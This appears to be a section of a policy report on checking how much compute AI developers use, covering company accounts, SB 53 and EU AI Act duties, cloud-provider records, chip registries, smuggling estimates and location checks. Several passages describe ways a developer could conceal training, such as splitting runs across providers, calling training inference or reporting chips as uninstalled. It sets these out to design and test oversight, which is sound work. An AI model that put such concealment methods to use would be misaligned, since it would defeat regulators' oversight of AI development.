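Private companies need not publish accounts like these. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid nearly half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That payment is close to the $17 billion that Brockman's testimony implies for compute, but the match is partly a coincidence, because Microsoft also received a share of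 OpenAI's revenue and OpenAI rented compute from other companies too.

Large conglomerates publish extensive accounts, but these may not report the AI laboratory separately. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that belong to their parent companies, which also need them for advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI gives wide ranges for both laboratories because it does not know how the parents divide their chips. A parent could move a hundred thousand chips from advertising to a secret training run, and its total spending might not change.

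### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they handle catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

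The risk summary required by SB 53 is one of the few legal duties that deal specifically with internal use. But the law does not require a developer to say how many chip-hours its internal systems used or publish its training compute, although the developer has to know roughly what its training compute was to tell whether the law applies. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false statement about compute would fall under this rule only if it misled people about that risk.

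The EU AI Act comes closer to what a verifier needs. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, to document the computing resources and time they used for training, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act does not require them to make this information public, and officials must protect trade secrets.

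The EU AI Act does not cover all internal use of models. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. According to its preamble, they do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exempts a model like Anthropic's Model 2, though the argument would be weaker if the model helped to run or build a product that the company sells in Europe.

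In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As introduced, it would make developers of models above the same threshold take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the government details of training when asked. It does not set up a public record of compute.

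### Whether developers should publish training compute

Hannah Ritchie and her colleagues at Our World in Data, a research and statistics site, want companies to publish the figure voluntarily. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that publishing it would help people judge how fast AI is likely to advance. Progress comes partly from using more compute and partly from better methods. Growth in compute has physical limits because chip factories, data centres and power grids take time to build. Better methods face far fewer physical limits, so if they are driving most of the progress, AI could start to advance much faster.

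The public can't currently separate the two. Ritchie notes that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that researchers have no estimate for about half of the models in the data she uses. Most of the models without estimates are among the most advanced. She thinks the companies could publish the numbers almost immediately, since they already need them for regulators.

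Kevin Lacker, a reader of her article, objected that companies would count operations in different ways. They would, but the Joint Research Centre study found a gap between the two standard methods that is small compared with a factor of 30. Even with disagreements about what to include, a company's own figure would usually be much better than an outside estimate.

A better argument for secrecy is that competitors would learn from the numbers. If a company published its training compute, rivals could see how much of its lead came from better methods, which is also what Ritchie wants the public to see. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding other information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR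 had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping rivals move faster would harm safety as well as profits, but outsiders can't easily tell which of the two a particular redaction protects.

OpenAI has accepted part of the case for openness, writing in September, in an earlier post in the same series, that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading companies. A FLOP figure for each released model would not fully meet that aim or Ritchie's. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion at the rates assumed above, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on research compute in half a year, so most of that spending would still be unexplained. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies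 to report how they divide all of their compute and outside auditors to check the reports.

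## Records held by cloud providers and data-centre operators

A compute provider is a company that owns or runs AI data centres and supplies their capacity to others. The largest include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. When a developer rents its chips from a provider, the provider has a separate record of how many it supplied and for how long. A verifier could use that record to work out the developer's available compute without relying on the developer's own reports.

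*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out how regulators could use these companies as intermediaries. It compares them to banks, which must identify their customers, record transactions and report suspicious ones. A provider could similarly check customers' declarations against its own records and refer discrepancies to a regulator, mostly without reading code or data.

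### What a provider can see

Providers already collect most of the necessary information to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often also record technical details of their customers' jobs. The table is based mainly on their paper.

| Record | What it can show | Could a customer disguise it? |
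|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login addresses | Who is using the chips, and whether several accounts belong to one customer | Yes, with false details |
| Type and number of chips in the contract | The largest job the customer could run at one time | Hardly |
| Hours of use | Together with the number of chips, an upper limit on total compute | Hardly |
| Cluster layout | Which chips could have worked together on one job | Hardly, since the provider controls the network |
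| Traffic between servers | Large training runs need fast links and have regular patterns of exchange | Yes, but the job may run less efficiently |
| Traffic to and from the internet | A training run needs little, while serving users produces requests and replies | Partly, by adding traffic |
| Chip and memory activity | Usually steady in training and variable in inference | Yes, but the job may run less efficiently |
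| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and sometimes on what kind of job | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |

A verifier can rule out some workloads from the number of chips and the hours rented alone. Suppose a provider rents a developer 16,384 H100s for thirty days, or 11.8 million chip-hours. Running constantly at their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform 4.2 × 10^25 operations, or about twice as many at 8-bit precision. The verifier can therefore tell from the invoice, without guessing the utilisation, that the developer did not carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips that month.

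Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate. It is much less useful for working out what the developer did, partly because customers who reserve chips pay for them even when they are idle. For an empirical estimate, the provider would measure activity directly, for example with counters on the chips that record how many instructions have been executed. But some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which they control all the software. The provider can't easily read the counters on those servers, but it still controls the network and can see how much data passes between them.

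A provider would combine several of these records to tell training from inference. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a leading developer's training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them almost constantly busy and exchange little data with the internet. Researchers had already trained software to classify jobs from such measurements. One group used a public dataset of over 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster and distinguished AI jobs of ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

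Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to commercial data centres. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standardised software and only a few hardware arrangements. An error rate of 5% could also be too high, since a provider that classified 1,000 large jobs would get about 50 wrong and might report innocent customers. The signs of training also change as methods do. Reinforcement learning, for example, mixes inference into training, which makes a steady load a less reliable sign.

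These records don't show which model a customer ran or what data it used, which limits how well a provider could help to enforce some rules. For example, the American executive order of 2023 set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models based on DNA or RNA (Hyperdimensional, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*). A run of that size takes about 70,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $140,000 at $2 an hour. Many customers place orders that large, and a provider could not tell from their bills which orders were for biological models.

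### Reporting rules in the United States, the EU and China

In October 2023, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommended that the United States require providers of AI compute to identify their customers, as banks do. Microsoft had already made a similar proposal. The executive order that President Biden signed that month covered part of what the paper recommended.

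Besides making developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, the order required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if the links between its machines were fast enough. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at their 16-bit peak. A cluster just below the limit could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation, so the government could have learned of such a run only from the developer.

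The order also told the Commerce Department to make American providers report when foreign customers trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whether or not it was training AI. Because the rule covered only foreign customers, the reports would not have helped anyone check what American developers said about their own training runs.

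President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the proposed rule kept part of its legal basis because it also rested on an order from his first term. The department still had not made the proposal binding by June 2026, when *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stated that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

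American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent similar chips over the internet. Congress has debated the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat such remote access as an export. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), if the bill became law and the Commerce Department issued rules under it, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Carnegie also gives the argument that leaving access open lets the US government learn about Chinese technology firms' activities through American cloud companies.

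On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control office released an interim final rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips, CNAS reported. Agencies can usually put such a rule into effect before considering public comments, so the description from June may be out of date for Chinese customers. But because the rule is about Chinese companies, it is unlikely to help anyone check how much compute Anthropic or OpenAI used.

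The EU's AI Act puts its reporting duties on developers and does not require their cloud providers to report training runs. European energy rules, however, require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity, enough for roughly 300 H100s, to report their energy use, installed power and incoming and outgoing data traffic, among other things. Operators had to file their first reports by May 2024. The figures cover a whole site, so on their own they don't show how much of it a particular developer used.

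Lu found only signs that the Chinese government might be considering measures based on compute. Chinese law already requires many online services to check their users' real identities, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help the intelligence services when asked. The government could therefore probably get a provider's records without any special AI rule, but foreign verifiers could not. Foreign customers of American companies also worry about government access. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the American government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts under a foreign intelligence law.

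### Splitting work across accounts and providers

A developer could divide a training run among several accounts or providers, one after another or at the same time, much as bank customers sometimes split a large payment so that each part is too small for the bank to report, a practice known as "structuring". The developer could also disguise the run as something else.

A developer can easily evade a threshold based only on total compute by splitting a run among providers. If it divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into five equal stages, each at a different provider, each provider sees only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. But if the whole run takes ninety days, each provider also sees one customer using about 33,000 H100s at once for eighteen days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate at which customers use compute as well as the total. Heim and Egan's *Accessing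 Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* (2023), an earlier submission to the Commerce Department, advised monitoring use below the threshold too, partly to detect customers who split up their use to stay under it.

Heim and colleagues also think the small number of large providers would make structuring difficult. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the next generation's training run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few companies have enough chips. This argument is persuasive for a run ten times the threshold, but a run twice the threshold would need only three providers. To add up the parts of a split run, providers would also have to share information about their customers, which could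 expose commercial secrets and might conflict with competition law.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a procedure for adding up the pieces of a split workload. For each job, a provider compares total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers with set limits. The procedure classes a job as training if it exceeds all three limits, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. For a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations for a single job.

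The procedure then combines a customer's flagged jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, it marks the customer for inspection. Adding fake activity would not help a customer disguise a run, because the extra activity can only raise the figures.

The paper bases its conclusion on assumptions and does not test the procedure on real customers. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that they know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. If CNAS was right about American law in June, the law did not require providers to know who their customers were or to report large jobs.

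The procedure would also produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want to set the limit on operations per second low enough that a developer staying below it would need at least three years to train a leading model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 10^18 operations per second, which some 2,700 H100s could perform at 40% utilisation. A company that serves a popular AI product could easily exceed that without training anything, and the procedure, which has no separate category for inference, would still flag it. Someone would then have to carry out an unnecessary inspection, which Seferis and Fist accept because they consider a missed training run worse.

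They say the procedure could fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently. The experiments they cite reduced communication between groups of chips about 500-fold, but used models of at most a billion parameters and only four groups of eight H100s. They argue that a much larger run would still exchange enough data, at regular enough intervals, for providers to notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026) takes the possibility more seriously, arguing that recent advances could allow developers to train the largest models on scattered hardware instead of in large data centres.

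This exception normally applies to inference. A developer could spread its internal inference over several providers without any traffic between them that would connect the jobs. A verifier would then have to rely on the customer's identity and add up every provider's bills.

### Whether the provider is independent

A provider's records are most useful when the provider has no reason to protect the developer. Google and Meta run their AI models largely in their own data centres, so there may be no outside supplier to ask how many chips they used. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to compute that a company supplies to itself. For such companies, they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections, and they cite financial regulators' experience with corporations that run their own banks. The same problem is more severe with government-owned clusters.

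Some developers rent compute from companies that have invested in them. Amazon supplies compute to Anthropic and owns part of it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Heim and colleagues think such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain financially if the developer makes rapid progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and, in the longer run, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

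A provider and its customer could more easily hide what the chips were used for than how many chip-hours were bought. At $2 an hour, 100 million chip-hours cost $200 million, which appears in both companies' accounts. To conceal the purchase, each would have to misstate its accounts or describe the payment as something else. Reporting the right number of chip-hours but calling a training run inference would be much easier, because the payment would not change. A friendly provider's records are therefore probably most reliable on the number of chips and hours, and least reliable on how the customer used them.

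Even an honest provider can vouch only for its own chips. Anthropic rents from several companies, including SpaceX, so a verifier would need a complete list of its suppliers before trusting the total. A verifier could also count resold capacity twice. If one company owns the chips and a second rents them and resells the capacity to a developer, both will have records of the same chip-hours.

Even a completely independent provider would have trouble separating a developer's internal inference from the inference the developer sells when both run on the same chips. Customers' requests often go first to the developer's servers, which then pass them to the model. In that case, the provider sees traffic between two of the developer's machines and can't tell whether a request came from a paying user or from an AI agent writing the developer's code.

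Traffic volume doesn't help much either. At about four characters per token, the 10 trillion tokens of internal inference in the earlier example come to 40 terabytes of text, or an average of 5 megabytes a second over the quarter. A good home internet connection could carry that, so it would be hard to notice among a large data centre's other traffic.

Providers know more when they sell access to a developer's model through their own cloud service, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude, because they have sales records for that part of the inference. A developer could also agree to run its internal work in separate accounts, which would let the provider report chip-hours for internal work and other work separately. But the provider would still rely on the developer to put each job in the right account.

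### Legal limits in the United States

American cloud companies promise their customers a good deal of privacy. Amazon's terms commit it not to access or use customers' content without their consent, and to disclose it only when the law requires. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, and Amazon and Microsoft let them keep the keys to themselves. All three also offer confidential computing, in which special hardware hides the data from the provider even during processing.

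Lu argues that these protections matter legally as well as technically. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and does not normally apply to a private company unless it is acting as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court considered Google's scanning of files for images of child sexual abuse. The law required Google to report such images if it knew of them, but not to look for them, so the court held that Google was not acting for the government. By the same reasoning, Lu expects a provider could report training runs it already knew about without becoming a government agent. A law that made it search its customers' data would be harder to defend.

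Billing records have less protection than the data itself. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the numbers a person had dialled, which the telephone company recorded for its own business purposes, and distinguished them from the contents of the calls. Lu thinks that purchases of compute and logs of its use would probably be treated like the dialled numbers, while encrypted data would remain protected.

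This is a prediction, and the courts could draw the line elsewhere. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's records of where a mobile phone had been, partly because the records revealed so much. Minute-by-minute measurements from every chip might also reveal something about a customer's methods. If a provider collected them only because the government told it to, they would look less like ordinary business records than invoices do.

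Views also differ on encrypted data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot by itself create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. Lu sides with those who compare it to a lock, and notes that the Supreme Court has since become more willing to treat digital data differently from physical objects. It is also unclear whether customers give up their rights by accepting a provider's terms of service, since some courts have treated such terms as consent to a search and others have not.

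Providers could object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts, such as how many chip-hours a customer used. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's proposed rule went further, because it would have required providers to judge whether a model could help with malicious activity. A law requiring providers to write software that broke their own encryption would face a stronger objection. The FBI demanded something similar from Apple in 2016 to unlock a phone, but got into it by other means before the courts settled the question. Some scholars reply that such software is a tool rather than a form of speech.

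Lu's main recommendation is to restrict reporting to objective measurements of compute and records of transactions. Hardware that can prove a particular fact about a job without revealing the rest might later allow more detailed checks, though Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. Lu acknowledges that regulators lose something if they receive less information. For compute accounting, the loss would mainly affect checks on claims about purpose, because providers could still report the number of chips and the hours of use.

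A developer that wants outsiders to believe its figures could avoid most of these disputes by asking all of its providers to confirm its chip-hours to an auditor. The Fourth Amendment allows a customer to consent to this disclosure, and the customer can waive the privacy terms that protect the customer. Providers might want to keep their prices secret, but the auditor would need only the type and number of chips and the hours.

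## Chip sales records and chip registries

Even if all of a developer's cloud providers confirm their figures to an auditor, the auditor still relies on the developer for the list of providers. The developer could leave one out, or own a data centre that nobody else knows about. To look for missing chips, a verifier can start with the factories and try to account for every chip they made. This gives evidence on subgoal 2B in Baker and colleagues' scheme, the absence of undeclared data centres.

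### From the factory to the rack

AI chips are made on silicon wafers. In 2023, Shavit put the number of factories that could make sufficiently advanced wafers at under two dozen worldwide. A packaging plant joins the pieces of silicon to stacks of fast memory, and a company such as Dell or Supermicro usually builds the chips into servers. Several companies therefore handle a chip before it is used, and each keeps its own records.

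| Step | Who has a record | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Making wafers | TSMC and other chipmakers | How many wafers each chip designer ordered |
| Packaging | Packaging plants and memory makers | Roughly how many finished chips each designer could have |
| First sale | The designer, such as Nvidia | Model, number, price and direct buyer |
| Building servers | Server makers | Which customer bought which machines |
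| Crossing a border | Customs authorities | Declared type, value and destination |
| Installation | The data-centre owner | Where each chip is and whether it works |
| Resale or scrapping | The owner, and the buyer if there is one | Often nothing that outsiders can check |

No single record tracks a chip from the factory to its current owner. TSMC knows how many wafers it made for Nvidia but not who ended up with the chips, and a server maker may not know that its customer resold the machines. Most of these records are private. Epoch AI estimates how much advanced wafer supply, packaging capacity and fast memory the leading chip designers used each quarter. The leading chips need all three, so these estimates can help a verifier judge whether a designer's sales figures are plausible.

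### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold mainly from its revenue. Nvidia reports its data-centre computing revenue every quarter. Epoch AI splits this among chip models, using what executives tell investors, and divides each part by the model's estimated average price.

Nvidia has disclosed enough sales data to test Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These are good estimates by the standards of the field, but a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100. The 460,000 Blackwell chips missing from the estimate are equivalent to over a million H100s, about as much computing power as Epoch AI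 thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Other designers disclose less. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so there is no market price to divide its spending by. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its revenue, and the price from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the researchers are least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

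By the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's figures. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, which is a ceiling on all AI computing. That ceiling is 2,500 times the size of a 10^26 FLOP run, so it rules out almost nothing for a single developer without a breakdown of the chips by owner.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI chips, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and information about large data centres. It attributes over 70% of the total to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with about a quarter belonging to Google. It attributes just over 5% to Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips. The method can produce large errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected one that had inflated the world total by about a million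 H100-equivalents because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice.

### From owners to users

Most leading developers don't own the chips they use, so Epoch AI makes separate estimates of the computing power available to five of them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figure for power capacity |
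| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Estimates of Google's chips and DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Estimates of Meta's chips and the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its data centres |

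Together the five developers had about 6 million chips, less than a third of the world's total. These figures count the chips available to each developer, not how much those chips were used. They are nearly a year old, and Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026. But it puts SpaceXAI at about 1.1 million by mid-2026, even after its parent company had rented a whole data centre to Anthropic.

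SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its parent owns most of the chips, keeps them at two sites and has described both to investors. Anthropic's figure is less well supported. It comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its computing power had been in the same proportion, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic hold 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, which makes the higher figure more believable.

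When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the compute could also be attributed to either company. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude, and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used in this way and counted only its 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, and thinks this choice could change the estimates by 10–25%.

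For OpenAI, 25% would be about 435,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could complete a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days. A verifier therefore needs to settle this definition before comparing a developer's total with its declared uses. The definition may depend on the claim being checked, because a developer may be unable to move these chips from serving customers to research.

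### Chips that the estimates miss

The totals are least reliable where someone has a reason to hide the chips. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first adds up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

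Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion. Earlier estimates of the number of smuggled chips are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

Comparing two records can expose a gap, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it surveyed the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it.

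China also makes its own chips. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, and foreign verifiers have no sales records to confirm how many chips Huawei makes. A count of Nvidia's customers would also miss Google's TPUs, which are now a large part of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. They have the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

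Sales figures include chips that are not yet in use, which may be in transit, in storage or waiting for a building with enough power. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to use, but says there is little direct evidence about the delay. On that assumption, Google was running about 69% of its AI chips at the end of 2025, and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents were not yet in use. An owner could hide a secret job by reporting that the chips running it were not yet installed.

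Old and broken chips distort the totals less. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, because sales have grown so fast that chips from before 2024 are a small part of the stock. They matter more when a verifier checks a single company, because the company could report working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere.

### How a registry would work

A chip registry would replace many of these estimates with a list of chips and their owners. In Shavit's version, inspectors or cameras first count the wafers at the factory. Each company in the supply chain is responsible for the wafers or chips it holds until the next company takes over. When a chip reaches its final owner, an international body records its unique serial number and the owner's name. Owners must then report every resale and every chip that breaks.

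Inspectors would check the list by choosing chips at random. They could visit the data centre or have the owner send the server to a neutral site. They would confirm the serial number, which shows that the owner still has the chip, and look for signs of tampering. Few inspections are enough to catch a large discrepancy:

inspections needed = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here *q* is the share of chips that would reveal a violation, and *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one of them. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in the registry and has secretly sold 1,000 of them, so *q* is 1%. About 230 inspections would give a 90% chance of asking for a chip that the company can't produce. If it had sold 5,000 chips, 45 inspections would be enough.

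Shavit proposes using the same inspections to detect forbidden training runs, by checking the snapshots of model weights that each chip would save. If an owner had 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP), the same chance would require 24,300 inspections a year, or nearly a quarter of the chips. The calculation covers only runs that are at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run reaches the limit looks the same as one from a permitted run, and inspectors need time to catch a later snapshot.

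Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The world's total computing power has probably passed that level during 2026, since the amount sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The number of inspectors would have to grow with it.

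Random inspections miss chips that were never registered, because inspectors draw their sample from the registry. Chips therefore need to be counted at the factory, but it is too late to do that for those already sold. In 2023 Shavit estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of these, many without the necessary security features and some that governments might be unable to find. Nvidia had sold millions more by late 2025. Several owners could also each lend a few chips to a shared run, which would make an inspection of any one owner less likely to find evidence.

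### Checking where a chip is

A chip could also help to prove its own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers in several places send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. Its owner could delay the reply further but could not make it arrive sooner.

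The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which shows that the reply came from that chip. If the owner extracts the key, another device in Singapore can answer while the chip is used in China. Shavit expects an owner with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat such protections, but usually not without damaging the chip in ways an inspector would notice. Location checks would therefore reduce the number of inspections needed but not replace them.

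Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, each of them perhaps too small to attract attention, but all the chips come from a few factories.

### American law in December 2026

No country appears to keep a general registry of AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would create a narrower requirement for exported AI chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for these chips. The department could choose among several kinds, including location signals and "periodic" visits to the buyer's site. Rehman argues that the visits should be random, because a company that knows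 when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account.

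The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed it.

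Nvidia has started tracking some chips before being legally required to. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that since 30 November, Nvidia has required newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are. The software relies on data from the servers and on reply times, and covers over 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by October 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that companies exporting certain less advanced chips to China under licence must also document who uses them and restrict resale.

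All of these measures are meant to keep chips out of China and would do little to verify what American developers say about themselves. Epoch AI calculates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. A chip that goes from TSMC to a data centre in Indiana would not normally fall under the American rules for exported chips.

### What a perfect registry would show

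If a registry listed every AI chip in the world, with its owner and location and without errors, a verifier could use it to work out who was capable of a large job. Anyone who had only 5,000 H100s and didn't rent or borrow more could not have carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, because that takes about 33,000 H100s. If a government agency claimed to have no large AI cluster of its own, the verifier could confirm or refute the claim directly from the registry.

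For the leading developers, the list would mostly name their suppliers. The chips that Anthropic uses would be listed under Amazon, and a verifier would need the rental contracts to connect them to Anthropic. Google's entry would not separate DeepMind's chips from those used by the rest of the company.

Even with perfect figures for a developer's chips, the verifier would know only how much computation the developer could have done. If Anthropic had exactly 1.19 million H100-equivalents for ninety days, it could have performed about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The registry would rule out a run of 10^28 FLOP in that time, but it would be equally consistent with a secret run of 10^27 FLOP, with ninety days of serving customers, and with idle chips. To distinguish these cases, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips did, and their electricity use is one of the few signs of this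 that outsiders can measure.

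## Electricity data, permits and satellite images

A large AI site needs high-capacity power lines or its own generators. Its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so it also needs cooling equipment, which is often visible from above. A verifier can use these signs to estimate how many chips a site could hold, without relying on the developer's accounts or a chipmaker's sales figures, and to look for undeclared sites.

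### From power to chips

Each chip shares a server with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. The building also uses power for cooling and loses some in distribution. The conversion has to allow for both:

chips ≈ facility power ÷ (cooling and distribution overhead × power per chip with its share of the server)

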